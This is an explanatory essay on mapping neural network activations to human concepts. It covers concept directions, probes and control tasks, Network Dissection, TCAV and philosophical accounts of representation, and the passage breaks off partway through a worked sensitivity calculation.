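# Mapping neural network representations to human concepts, and what such explanations are for

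## Neural networks, their internal representations and the three aims of explaining them

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "zebra", through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers used in these steps. It runs the network on many examples, compares its outputs with the right answers, and adjusts the numbers until errors become rare. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has 62 million of these numbers, according to *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020). The trained network may work very well, but training doesn't provide an explanation of why it gives a particular answer.

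The field of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) tries to supply such accounts. One branch links patterns inside the network to concepts people already have, such as "striped" or "negative sentiment". Researchers have developed many ways to make this link, but they disagree about what it is for.

### From a photograph to a list of numbers

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, enters the network as 150,528 numbers: one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. These numbers pass through a stack of layers. A layer is a set of small computing units that all work on the output of the layer before. Each unit multiplies its incoming numbers by its own weights, adds up the products and a constant, and, in a very common design, replaces a negative result with zero:

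$$a = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The result $a$ is the unit's activation for that input. For example, a unit might have two neighbouring pixels as its inputs, with weights 1 and −1 and a constant of 0. A bright pixel (0.9) to the left of a dark one (0.1) gives an activation of 0.8, and two equally grey pixels give 0. This unit therefore responds to an edge between light and dark. Units in the next layer combine many such activations, and this repeats layer by layer up to a final layer with one score per category. After training, only the activations change from one photograph to the next, because the weights are fixed.

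*FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) splits the network at some layer $l$ and writes it as $f(x) = h_l(g_l(x))$. The first $l$ layers, $g_l$, turn the image $x$ into a list of activations, and the remaining layers, $h_l$, turn those activations into scores. The remaining layers receive no other information about the image. In ResNet50, a widely used image network, the list after the last convolutional layer has 100,352 entries. In some recent models, the last such list reaches 1,049,600.

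Anyone who has the model can print the list, but a reader learns nothing about zebras from seeing that entry 40,317 equals 2.6. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) describe this problem as a mismatch between two spaces. The network's state is a point in a space whose axes are pixels and activations, while people think in a space whose axes are concepts. They define an interpretation as a function from the first space to the second. They expect this function to be imperfect, since it may fail for some of what happens in the network and will never cover every concept that people have.

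Length is also an obstacle, though probably a lesser one. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, point out that nobody can grasp a prediction to which thousands of features contribute, even if they can inspect every weight. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, hold that a simple model is its own best explanation and that a complex one cannot be. Zhang and colleagues require an explanation to use terms from people's knowledge of the task. By their definition, the source code of the Linux operating system is interpretable, even though a developer may find it overwhelming. The activations fail that requirement at any length, since ten unlabelled numbers would explain a zebra no better than a hundred thousand.

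### Activation space and directions in it

An internal representation is a pattern of activations that carries information about something and that later computation may use. The pattern can be in a single unit or spread over a whole layer, and *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) sorts the field's methods by which of the two they examine. Representations also change with depth. Kim and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read concepts from successive layers of a network. The classifiers could detect colours at every depth, but their accuracy on objects and other more abstract concepts rose in the later layers.

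A geometrical picture helps with patterns that spread over a layer. If we treat each activation as a coordinate, a layer of $m$ units defines an $m$-dimensional space, called the activation space, and each photograph is a point in it. With two units, the space can be drawn on paper. Suppose someone takes three photographs of plain horses, digitally adds stripes to a copy of each, and runs all six pictures through the network. The numbers below are invented.

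| Photograph | Activations, plain | Activations, striped | "Zebra" score in network A, plain → striped | "Zebra" score in network B, plain → striped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (5, 4) | 2 → 9 | −1 → −1 |
| 2 | (2, 2) | (6, 5) | 4 → 11 | −2 → −2 |
| 3 | (3, 0) | (7, 3) | 3 → 10 | 9 → 9 |

In every row, the stripes move the point by the same step, 4 to the right and 3 up. Scaled to length 1, this step is the vector (0.8, 0.6), a direction in activation space. In this toy case it is a concept direction for "striped", because moving along it means more stripes. A photograph's score along this direction is its first coordinate times 0.8 plus its second times 0.6. The plain horses score 1.4, 2.8 and 2.4 and the striped ones 6.4, 7.8 and 7.4, so any cut-off around 4.6 separates the two groups. A new photograph at (6, 2) would score 6.0, on the striped side.

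Real photographs do not come in such neat pairs, and their activations are scattered, so researchers estimate the direction from two sets of images, one with the concept and one without. Schmalwasser and colleagues take the vector from the average activations of all the images to the average of the striped ones. Kim and colleagues train a linear classifier to separate the two sets and take the vector perpendicular to its boundary, which they call a concept activation vector. Both methods assume that the network represents the concept along a straight line.

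Networks A and B in the table share the layer just described and differ only in what comes after it. In A, the "zebra" score is the sum of the two activations, and stripes raise it by 7 each time. In B, the score is three times the first activation minus four times the second, and stripes don't change it. The stripes are equally easy to read from the activations in both networks, but only A's output depends on them. Lee and colleagues note that a probe, a small classifier that reads a concept from the activations, may likewise pick up a correlation that the network does not use.

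### Does a zebra classifier use stripes?

An image classifier may correctly label most photographs of zebras on dry grassland as "zebra". A person asked to explain the label might say that the animal looks like a horse and has stripes. The classifier may also rely on the stripes, or it may rely on the animal's outline, the grass or some mixture of these. Its accuracy is consistent with any of these possibilities. Kim and colleagues, who made this example well known, tested the image network GoogLeNet and found that "striped" was consistently the most important for "zebra" among the texture concepts they compared.

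That result does not carry over to every classifier, because researchers still dispute which visual cues such networks depend on. Geirhos and colleagues showed in 2019 that when a picture combined the shape of one thing with the surface texture of another, common image networks tended to follow the texture, whereas people followed the shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) objected that a forced choice between cues reveals little about ordinary pictures, so they removed one cue at a time instead. A standard ResNet50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they destroyed local shape by cutting the images into small patches and shuffling them.

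Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, replied that shuffling may do more damage than smoothing. They estimated how much information about the category each distortion destroys and compared distortions of similar severity. All five convolutional networks they tested then lost more accuracy from blurred texture than from distorted shape. But they also replaced the shuffled patches with a gentler warping of the image, so matching severity may not explain the whole reversal. Neither result would settle the zebra case, because stripes are both a repeating pattern, which Burgert and colleagues count as texture, and a set of local contours, which they count as shape.

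*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) distinguishes how far a network represents shape from how much shape contributes to its classifications, two quantities that are easily confused in this debate. Networks A and B differ in this way with respect to stripes.

### Parts of the input or internal representations

Many of the best-known explanation methods produce attributions, which are scores for how much each part of the input contributed to the output. These scores, usually shown as a map laid over the photograph, would not refer to stripes.

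*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) starts from the last convolutional layer, whose activations still correspond to places in the image. It calculates how strongly the "zebra" score responds to small changes in each of that layer's maps, sums the maps, weighted by those responses, and keeps the positive part. The result is a coarse heat map, 14 by 14 cells for the older networks VGG and AlexNet.

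LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, uses only the network's inputs and outputs. It divides the photograph into patches of similar pixels, greys out random sets of patches and records how the probability of "zebra" changes. It then fits a weighted sum over a few patches to approximate the network's output for variants of this one photograph, and the weights serve as the explanation.

SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. It starts from the network's average prediction, reveals the input's features one at a time, and credits each feature with the resulting change in the prediction. Because the credits depend on the order, SHAP averages them over all possible orders. The averaged credits add up exactly to the difference between the network's prediction for that input and its average prediction.

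For a photograph of a zebra, these methods might all highlight the animal's flank. But the flank has stripes, a coat colour and the outline of a horse's belly, and the map does not show which of these the network used. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge this problem for the category "tiger cat". Their heat map locates the cat but leaves it unclear why the network predicts a tiger cat, so they combine it with a finer pixel-level method that brings out the stripes. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that patches cannot explain why a network labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tone covers the whole image.

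The viewer of an attribution map has to supply the explanation, as Zhang and colleagues observe, and can get it wrong. Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures with captions written into them, estimated whether each network depended more on the picture or the caption, and showed maps from two other attribution methods to 50 online workers. The workers identified the right answer 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The experiment was artificial, with three categories and two kinds of map, so it doesn't show that attribution fails in general. But it suggests why someone who wants to know whether a network relies on stripes might prefer to test for that concept directly.

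To explain a network by its internal representations, researchers choose a concept, look for a matching pattern in the activations, and may then test how that pattern affects the output. Grad-CAM also uses internal activations, but it produces a map of the input. Lee and colleagues found that almost all earlier surveys of explainable AI dealt mainly with maps of important input features and only a few covered concepts.

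This kind of work is called both explainability and interpretability, and authors disagree on whether the terms differ in meaning. *Transparent AI*, a 2025 white paper, uses interpretability for how a model functions internally and explainability for why it made a particular decision. In the interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), seven of fifteen participants called the terms interchangeable, although ten took interpretability to concern the model and its inner workings. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, distinguishes the terms but then uses them interchangeably, as do Zhang and colleagues. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, still finds the usage inconsistent and attributes this to the intuitions of different disciplines.

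### Three aims

Someone who says "the network called this a zebra because of the stripes" may have any of several aims. One is faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes how the model actually reaches its output. The zebra explanation is faithful only if the network used the stripes.

Another aim is usefulness, the degree to which an explanation helps a given person with a given task. A zoologist who sorts photographs from automatic cameras may want to know which labels to check by hand, while a developer may want to find a fault before the zoologist does. The same sentence about stripes can therefore help one of them and not the other.

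The remaining aim is predictive control, the ability to forecast a model's behaviour and to change it in an intended way. An example of forecasting would be predicting the network's output for a zebra so muddy that its stripes do not show. An example of control would be raising the "zebra" score by adding to the activations along the stripe direction.

Researchers rank these aims differently, and some define one in terms of another. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) argues for a framework centred on human users and what they can do with the results, but acknowledges that others defend the field as basic science or value it chiefly for AI safety. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) includes prediction in its definition of faithfulness, so a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs.

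An explanation can still meet one of these aims without meeting another. A complete printout of the network's arithmetic would be perfectly faithful but would help almost nobody, and *XALIGN* (2026) treats faithfulness as necessary for a good explanation but no guarantee that people can act on it. A zoologist might sort photographs faster by assuming that the network relies on stripes, even if it actually relies on the outline, as long as the two nearly always occur together. A developer might find a vector that reliably raises the "zebra" score without any idea of what it represents. Explaining the model also differs from explaining the world, and Holmberg, Davidsson and Linde (2023), in *Mapping Knowledge Representations to Concepts*, found the literature ambiguous about which of the two was the goal. If the classifier turns out to depend on dry grass, that is a discovery about the classifier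 and the photographs it was trained on, not about what makes an animal a zebra.

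## What a concept is, and when a network can be said to have one

A classifier that relies on dry grass may still label most zebras correctly. Whether it has the concept "zebra" depends on what having a concept involves, and philosophers and psychologists have proposed several answers.

### Definitions, prototypes and abilities

On the oldest account, a concept is a definition, a list of conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. A bachelor, for example, is an unmarried man. A network with such a concept of a zebra would check conditions such as "belongs to the horse family" and "has stripes", and give the label only when all of them held. But few everyday concepts have a definition that holds in unusual cases. This one would wrongly exclude the few zebras that have spots instead of stripes.

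In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people consider some members of a category better examples than others. A robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin. Prototype theories therefore treat a concept as a summary of its typical members, and anything similar enough to the summary falls under the concept. A network could quite easily have a concept in this sense. Its average activations for many zebra photographs could serve as the summary, and distance from that average could measure similarity. But similarity depends on which differences count. If nearly all the training photographs showed zebras on dry grass, a horse on dry grass might lie closer to the average than a zebra in snow.

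On a third account, a concept is an ability. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, adopts a version that doesn't require consciousness or mental states. He distinguishes a concept's extension, everything that falls under it, from its meaning. A network shows that it has the extension if its activations sort things correctly. To have the meaning, it must also represent some inferential relations, for example that a cat is an animal and usually has fur and four legs.

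Räz sees evidence that networks learn some of these relations. One network, trained to recognise scenes such as airfields and hangars, developed a unit that seemed to detect airplanes, although its training labels named only scenes. But the unit might instead respond to shiny tubes with horizontal bars. Räz connects this to the philosopher W. V. Quine's problem that the same observations can fit several interpretations of a term. Any finite set of striped pictures also fits other concepts, such as "has many parallel edges". Räz recommends checking whether independent methods detect the same concept, and testing the methods on artificial pictures labelled for parts and textures as well as whole objects. He accepts that such agreement raises confidence but doesn't prove that the network has the concept.

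### Replacing a vague concept with a more exact one

"Concept" and "represent" are both vague words. In 1950 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap described a way to deal with such words, which he called explication: replacing a vague concept with a more exact and more fruitful one. An explication is judged by how well it serves a purpose, not as true or false. Carnap's example was "fish". The everyday word once covered whales, because they live in water and swim. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that requires gills and cold blood, which excludes whales. Carnap asked that the new concept be similar enough to the old one to take over most of its uses, that it have exact rules, that it support many general statements, and that it be as simple as these other demands allow. The zoologists' concept is fruitful because far more is true of all animals with gills than of everything that swims.

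A concept direction is an explication in this sense. It replaces the vague "striped" with an exact rule, such as a score above 4.6 along a certain vector. The arithmetic makes the rule exact, but researchers still have to show that the rule agrees well enough with what people call striped and that it helps explain anything.

"Represent" also needs clarifying, since machine-learning researchers often call any intermediate activation a "representation". In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) use a stricter sense from philosophy, in which a representation is an internal component whose function is to encode information about something external and thereby drive behaviour. They also distinguish the vehicle, the pattern that does the encoding, from the content, what the pattern is about. Researchers use "feature" for both. A "stripe feature"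 may be a vector in the network or the stripes on the animal, so a claim about one can easily be mistaken for a claim about the other.

### Information, use and error

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turns the stricter sense into three testable conditions. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the system uses that information to perform its task, and if the activations could in principle misrepresent the property. Harding presents these as building blocks that many philosophers of cognitive science accept, rather than a complete theory.

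To test for information, Harding uses a probe. If the probe can predict the property for inputs outside its training set, the activations carry information about it. The probe's error also sets a minimum on how much:

$$I(Z;h) \ge H(Z) - L$$

Here $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the property $Z$ before anyone looks at the activations $h$, $L$ is the probe's expected cross-entropy loss, and $I(Z;h)$ is the information the activations carry about $Z$, all in bits. If half of the photographs show stripes, $H(Z)$ is 1 bit, so a probe with a loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about stripes.

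Testing the condition of use requires an intervention. The experimenter changes the activations so that probes predict the property with less confidence, while altering information about other properties as little as possible, and checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a language model has to predict the verb after "the man with the children". If it uses the fact that the subject is singular, removing that information should shift its prediction from 99% "is" to something like an even split between "is" and "are". A shift from "is" to "was" might also make the output worse, but it would not be evidence that the model had used the subject's number.

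The toy networks A and B illustrate the test. They share a layer but compute the "zebra" score from it differently. For the first striped photograph, both produce the activations (5, 4), which score 6.4 along the stripe direction. If we move the activations back along that direction to the cut-off of 4.6, where a probe can no longer tell striped from plain, they become (3.56, 2.92). Network A's "zebra" score then falls from 9 to 6.48, while network B's stays at −1.

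Network B therefore encodes information about stripes that nothing downstream uses. It meets the information condition as fully as A does but fails the use condition, so by Harding's criteria its activations do not represent stripes. The ability account leads to the same conclusion, because the probe sorts the photographs and the network does nothing with the result.

Harding includes misrepresentation because researchers often want to explain a model's failures. Suppose the language model BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and someone suggests that it misrepresents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, an experimenter would alter the activations until probes classified the word as a noun, then check whether BERT rated the sentence as more likely to be grammatical.

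We can apply the same test to a zebra so muddy that its activations are (2, 2), on the plain side of the cut-off. Adding the stripe step of (4, 3) raises network A's "zebra" score from 4 to 11, which improves the output. A's activations therefore misrepresented the animal as plain. Adding the same step in network B has no effect. But if A's activations represent stripes visible in the photograph, rather than stripes on the animal, they were accurate.

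The forum essay *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* argues that information alone cannot make one of these readings correct, because a statistical relation contains no standard by which a state could be wrong. The standard is also supposed to belong to the system rather than to an outside interpreter. A language model that predicts the next word well has made no mistake by its own standard, even if the resulting sentence is false.

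Harding avoids much of this difficulty by specifying the task in advance, which makes representation task-relative. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this makes claims about representation less general and so less explanatory. The paper also drops the misrepresentation condition, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can still support robust success within a task. The objection to relativity seems weak for a zebra classifier, which has one known task. It matters more for a language model, because a task-relative representation might tell us little about the model's behaviour in other tasks.

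### When grass and stripes occur together

The classifier that relies on grass is a harder case than network B. Suppose that, in the available photographs, zebras are the only striped animals and the only animals on dry grass. A probe for "striped" will succeed even if the activations carry information only about grass, because grass predicts stripes. Removing what the probe reads will also lower the "zebra" score. The classifier then appears to use information about stripes, although its only information about them comes from the grass. Harding's requirement to hold other properties constant should prevent this mistake, but nobody can meet it with these photographs.

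Harding suggests testing the network on inputs that have one of the correlated properties without the other, such as zebras on concrete and horses on dry grass. If the label follows the grass and the stripe probe fails on these images, the activations represented grass. They may have represented it perfectly, in which case the error about the horse arises in the later layers, which treat grass as a sign of a zebra. Harding accepts that when experimenters cannot separate two properties, there may be no fact about which one the network represents.

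*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice et al., 2026) includes a related requirement in its definition of an interpretable model. If a model predicts "apple" because an object is small and round, then changing the background should not change the prediction. The grass classifier would fail this requirement for any explanation that mentions only the animal. It sorts familiar photographs but fails on unfamiliar ones, and nothing suggests that it has learned what else is true of zebras. On the ability account, it has at most part of the concept "zebra".

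### The linear representation hypothesis

These conditions do not require a concept to take any particular geometrical form. Most methods for finding concepts nevertheless assume the linear representation hypothesis. In its strong form, the hypothesis states that the activations at layer $l$ are approximately a weighted sum of fixed directions, one for each concept:

$$g_l(x) \approx b + z_1(x)\,v_1 + z_2(x)\,v_2 + \dots + z_k(x)\,v_k$$

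Here $v_i$ is the direction for concept $i$, $z_i(x)$ is the degree to which input $x$ has that concept, and $b$ is a constant. If the hypothesis is right, a weighted sum of the activations should give $z_i(x)$. Adding more of $v_i$ should also affect the later layers as if the concept were more strongly present. The best vector for reading a concept may differ from the vector that adds it, unless the directions are all at right angles. Weaker forms of the hypothesis claim only that many concepts behave this way.

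Some of the evidence dates from 2013, when Mikolov and colleagues found that word vectors in a simple language model supported a kind of arithmetic. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gave a point near "queen". In 2023, Marks and Tegmark found a direction that separated true from false statements in larger language models, and they could make a model treat false statements as true by shifting activations along it. Successful probes are weaker evidence, because a linear probe can only find linear information. In work that Harding discusses, Ravfogel and colleagues removed every direction from which a linear probe could read a property, but a non-linear probe could still recover the property.

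Even a concept with its own direction can be hard to isolate. In *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, Schut (2025) used artificial images in which the colour red was associated with triangles to varying degrees. When the association was stronger, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" became entangled, and "red" received a higher importance score for the class of striped triangles.

The best-known exception concerns the days of the week. In 2024, Engels and colleagues found that several language models arranged the seven days in a circle within a two-dimensional plane. When they altered a model's position on the circle, they could change its answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. A circle suits this calculation better than a line, because the day after Sunday is Monday again. If Monday is at angle 0, then day $k$ after it lies at

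$$\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi k}{7},\; \sin\tfrac{2\pi k}{7}\right)$$

A linear probe for "Monday" would still work, because Monday scores 1 along its own direction and its nearest neighbours score 0.62, so a cut-off of 0.8 separates it from the other days. Seven such probes, one for each day, would succeed without revealing that the days form a circle or that the model uses the circle to count. The circular arrangement contradicts the claim that every concept has a single direction, but not a looser version that allows small subspaces such as planes. In the same year, Csordás and colleagues found a more fundamental exception in some small recurrent networks, which distinguished positions in a sequence by the size of the activations rather than their direction.

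Other apparent exceptions may result from a poor choice of concept. Li and colleagues trained a network on moves in the board game Othello and found that linear probes did badly at detecting whether a square held a black or a white piece. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg later found that linear probes could very accurately detect whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

### Whether human words fit what networks learn

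The Othello researchers only had to switch to another pair of ordinary words, "mine" and "theirs". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that existing words will often be inadequate. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, and they expect even seemingly shared concepts to differ on closer inspection. One example is a "sentiment neuron", a single unit whose activation correlated fairly well with the sentiment of a text. The familiar name suggests that the unit tracks what people mean by sentiment. A new name for the machine's version, such as "sentiment-M", would remind researchers that they still have to find out how the two differ.

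Human languages also divide up the colours differently, and Räz describes research suggesting that each language balances accuracy against the number of terms. When the number of terms changes, the boundaries of all the colours move. Räz suggests that a network's concepts may depend in a similar way on the categories it must predict and on its capacity. He offers this only as an illustration, and researchers dispute whether networks compress information in this way.

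Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long enough description in ordinary words might capture any concept, but they think this would be cumbersome. Without the word "house", people would have to repeat a description each time, and they could not form words like "houseboat". They also argue that systems with superhuman abilities are likely to widen the gap between human and machine concepts, contrary to the objection that the gap will close as models grow.

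One proposal is to create neologisms, new words for human concepts that a machine should learn or for machine concepts that people should learn. To create one for a language model, researchers add a word to its vocabulary and train only that word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it in the network, until prompts containing the word produce the desired kind of response. In one demonstration, the language model Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9. It nearly always chose 5 or 7, so its chance of finding a randomly chosen target was only about 20% even after 100 guesses, compared with 69% after ten random guesses. A new word trained to mean "diverse" made the guesses much more varied.

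The researchers trained another new word to carry information in the opposite direction. They used pairs of responses that Gemma had rated high and low, so that the word would stand for Gemma's own notion of a good response. When they asked for responses that were extremely "good" in this sense, Gemma rated them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for responses that were extremely "not good". The negated word could produce a refusal, and refusals were often among the responses that Gemma rated lowest.

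*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on seven simple behaviours, such as flattery and brevity. On average, the new words closed 92% of the gap between Gemma's usual responses and the training examples. The researchers then asked Gemma what each word meant, had another model condense the answers into an English instruction, and replaced the word with that instruction. The instructions closed 83% of the gap.

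However, a private term explains nothing to a listener. Suppose a developer says that a network chose "zebra" because the photograph was very "dax", and defines "dax" as whatever a certain vector measures. The listener learns that something in the network mattered, but can't tell whether a muddy zebra would be dax or how to make the photograph less dax. In the earlier paper, Hewitt and colleagues concede part of this point. They say that a name lets people refer to a concept without understanding it, but that a useful neologism must stand for something the learner can come to understand. Their example is a study in which chess grandmasters learned concepts from the program AlphaZero.

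An odd result from the later study illustrates this worry. When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of a new word trained to produce single-sentence answers, one of its suggestions was "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut the average length of Gemma's responses from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the median for another model, Gemini, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. A user can get shorter answers from both models with "lack", but no English speaker would guess this effect from the word's meaning.

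The longer English instructions seem more promising, but where they work, the explanation comes from the ordinary words, and the new word is an abbreviation for them. They also do not always work. For the habit of using the word "like" very often, the new word reproduced the full effect, while the instruction reproduced only 32% of it. The test also measures how a model responds to an instruction, not whether a person understands it, and the example of "lack" shows that these can differ.

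Barbiero and colleagues offer a better standard for a shared term. A person and a model share the term "size" if the changes that make an object larger in the person's judgment also raise the model's score for size. If a hearer had studied enough examples to predict which changes would make a photograph more dax, they would have learned a concept, and the term would no longer be private.

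## Methods that look for concepts chosen in advance

To learn how a network handles the concept "striped", a researcher can collect examples of it and search the network's activations for a matching pattern. Probes, Network Dissection and concept activation vectors do this with a network that is already trained. Concept bottleneck models and concept whitening instead build the chosen concepts into the network during training. In both cases a person chooses the concepts, so the results will not include one that nobody thought to name.

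### Probes and control tasks

To train a probe, a researcher runs the network on labelled inputs and saves the activations from one layer, leaving the network's own weights fixed. The researcher then fits a small classifier that predicts the label from the activations alone, and measures its accuracy on inputs that played no part in the fitting. The usual linear probe has the form

$$p(y \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

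where $h$ is the list of activations, $A$ and $b$ are the numbers that the fitting adjusts, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities.

Much of this work concerns language. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on activations from ELMo, a language model of that period, to give each word in a sentence one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as "adjective" or "singular noun". A linear probe got 97.2% of the tags right. However, many English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe could also succeed by recognising each word and memorising its tag. High accuracy therefore doesn't by itself show that ELMo represents parts of speech.

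Hewitt and Liang devised control tasks to estimate how much a probe can memorise. They drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and used it wherever that word occurred, so "zebra" might be tagged as a verb in every sentence. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

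| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe with a hidden layer was a tenth of a point more accurate than the linear one on the real tags, but it was also far better at memorising random tags. Its extra accuracy is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced its accuracy on the real tags, so most of its capacity was unnecessary for that task.

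Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe did slightly better on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make words easier to identify. A linear probe still reached 96.3% when they replaced ELMo's trained sentence-processing layers with random, untrained ones, so high accuracy alone does not show that a network has learned grammar.

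Other researchers soon questioned the control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb, while a control task gives it the same tag every time, so the control task may be trivial and unlike language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. The objection seems partly right to me, because the tags, though random, depend on the word, and the activations do carry information about the word.

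*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that must be very complex or needs a lot of data to fit the labels scores worse than one that finds a simple rule.

Control tasks remain in use. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds one of the original kind for part-of-speech data in African languages. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to check for a different shortcut. Its probes predict whether patching an internal state from a language model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will recover the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position.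 The control therefore shuffles the real labels among states from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

A control only rules out the shortcut it was designed for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the target property. That is too strong when two properties occur together, since a probe for stripes that detects only the dry grass appearing with them would still score far higher on the real labels than on random ones. High selectivity shows that a simple classifier can extract something closely tied to the concept, but not that the network uses it.

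### Network Dissection

A probe can draw on a whole layer, whereas *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) examines one unit at a time. In a convolutional network, a unit applies the same weights at every place in an image, so each image produces a map of the unit's activations. The method compares this map with regions that people have labelled in the image.

The labels come from Broden, a collection of images with names for objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit, Bau and colleagues find the threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceed across the whole collection. They enlarge each activation map to the size of the labelled image and keep the area above the threshold. If $M_k(x)$ is that area for unit $k$ in image $x$, and $L_c(x)$ is the area with the label $c$, the score is the overlap divided by the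 combined area, summed over the images:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

Suppose a unit's active areas cover 100 pixels, the areas labelled "zebra" cover 150, and 50 pixels belong to both. The combined area is 200 pixels, so the score is 50/200, or 0.25.

Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept if the score exceeds 0.04, and name it after the concept with the highest score. This threshold is low enough that two areas of equal size reach it when they share about 8% of their pixels, so a "zebra detector" could be active mostly on other things. They report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks they compared. This supports their comparison of networks but doesn't show that any particular unit is named correctly.

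Online workers also judged whether the names fitted. For the units that people could interpret in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places, workers accepted 71% of the method's names and 91% of names written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. The method did worse there partly because Broden had too few words for simple colours and textures. In one mismatch, people described a unit as a detector of windows, while the method matched it to "chequered".

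Bau and colleagues also tested whether individual units match concepts better than arbitrary mixtures of units do. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units of that last layer, so that each new coordinate was a mixture of all the old ones. A later layer could undo the rotation exactly, so the network could still classify equally well. But the number of distinct concepts that matched a coordinate fell by 80%. The matches therefore depended on using the network's own units, and good classification didn't guarantee them.

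A high overlap score shows that a unit tends to be active where people see the concept, but not that the unit responds only to that concept or that later layers depend on the unit. A low score is harder to interpret, because the right word may be missing from Broden or the concept may be spread over many units. Lee and colleagues describe extensions that address these limits. Fong and colleagues found that combinations of units represented concepts better than single units did. Mu and colleagues matched units to compound descriptions such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", which raised the overlap scores. CLIP-Dissect replaces the labelled regions with a model that compares images with text, so units can be matched to any of 20,000 common English words. A larger vocabulary makes a good match more likely, but people still have to choose the vocabulary.

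### Concept activation vectors

A concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular to the boundary of a linear classifier that detects a concept. Kim and colleagues' method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), estimates whether a small step in that direction would raise the score of a class.

Let $a = g_l(x)$ be the activations for a photograph $x$ at layer $l$, and let $h_{l,k}(a)$ be the score that the remaining layers give to class $k$. If we move the activations a small distance $\epsilon$ along the concept vector $v$, activation $i$ changes by $\epsilon v_i$. The score then changes by about $\epsilon v_i$ times its rate of change with respect to that activation. Adding up these contributions and dividing by $\epsilon$ gives the sensitivity score:

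$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}(a + \epsilon v) - h_{l,k}(a)}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}(a) \cdot v$$

The gradient $\nabla h_{l,k}(a)$ is the list of all the rates of change. It usually differs from one photograph to the next, because the later layers are not linear.

Suppose that in some layer of a zebra classifier the vector for "striped" is (0.6, 0.8). For one zebra photograph, the gradient of the "zebra" score is (2, −1). The sensitivity is

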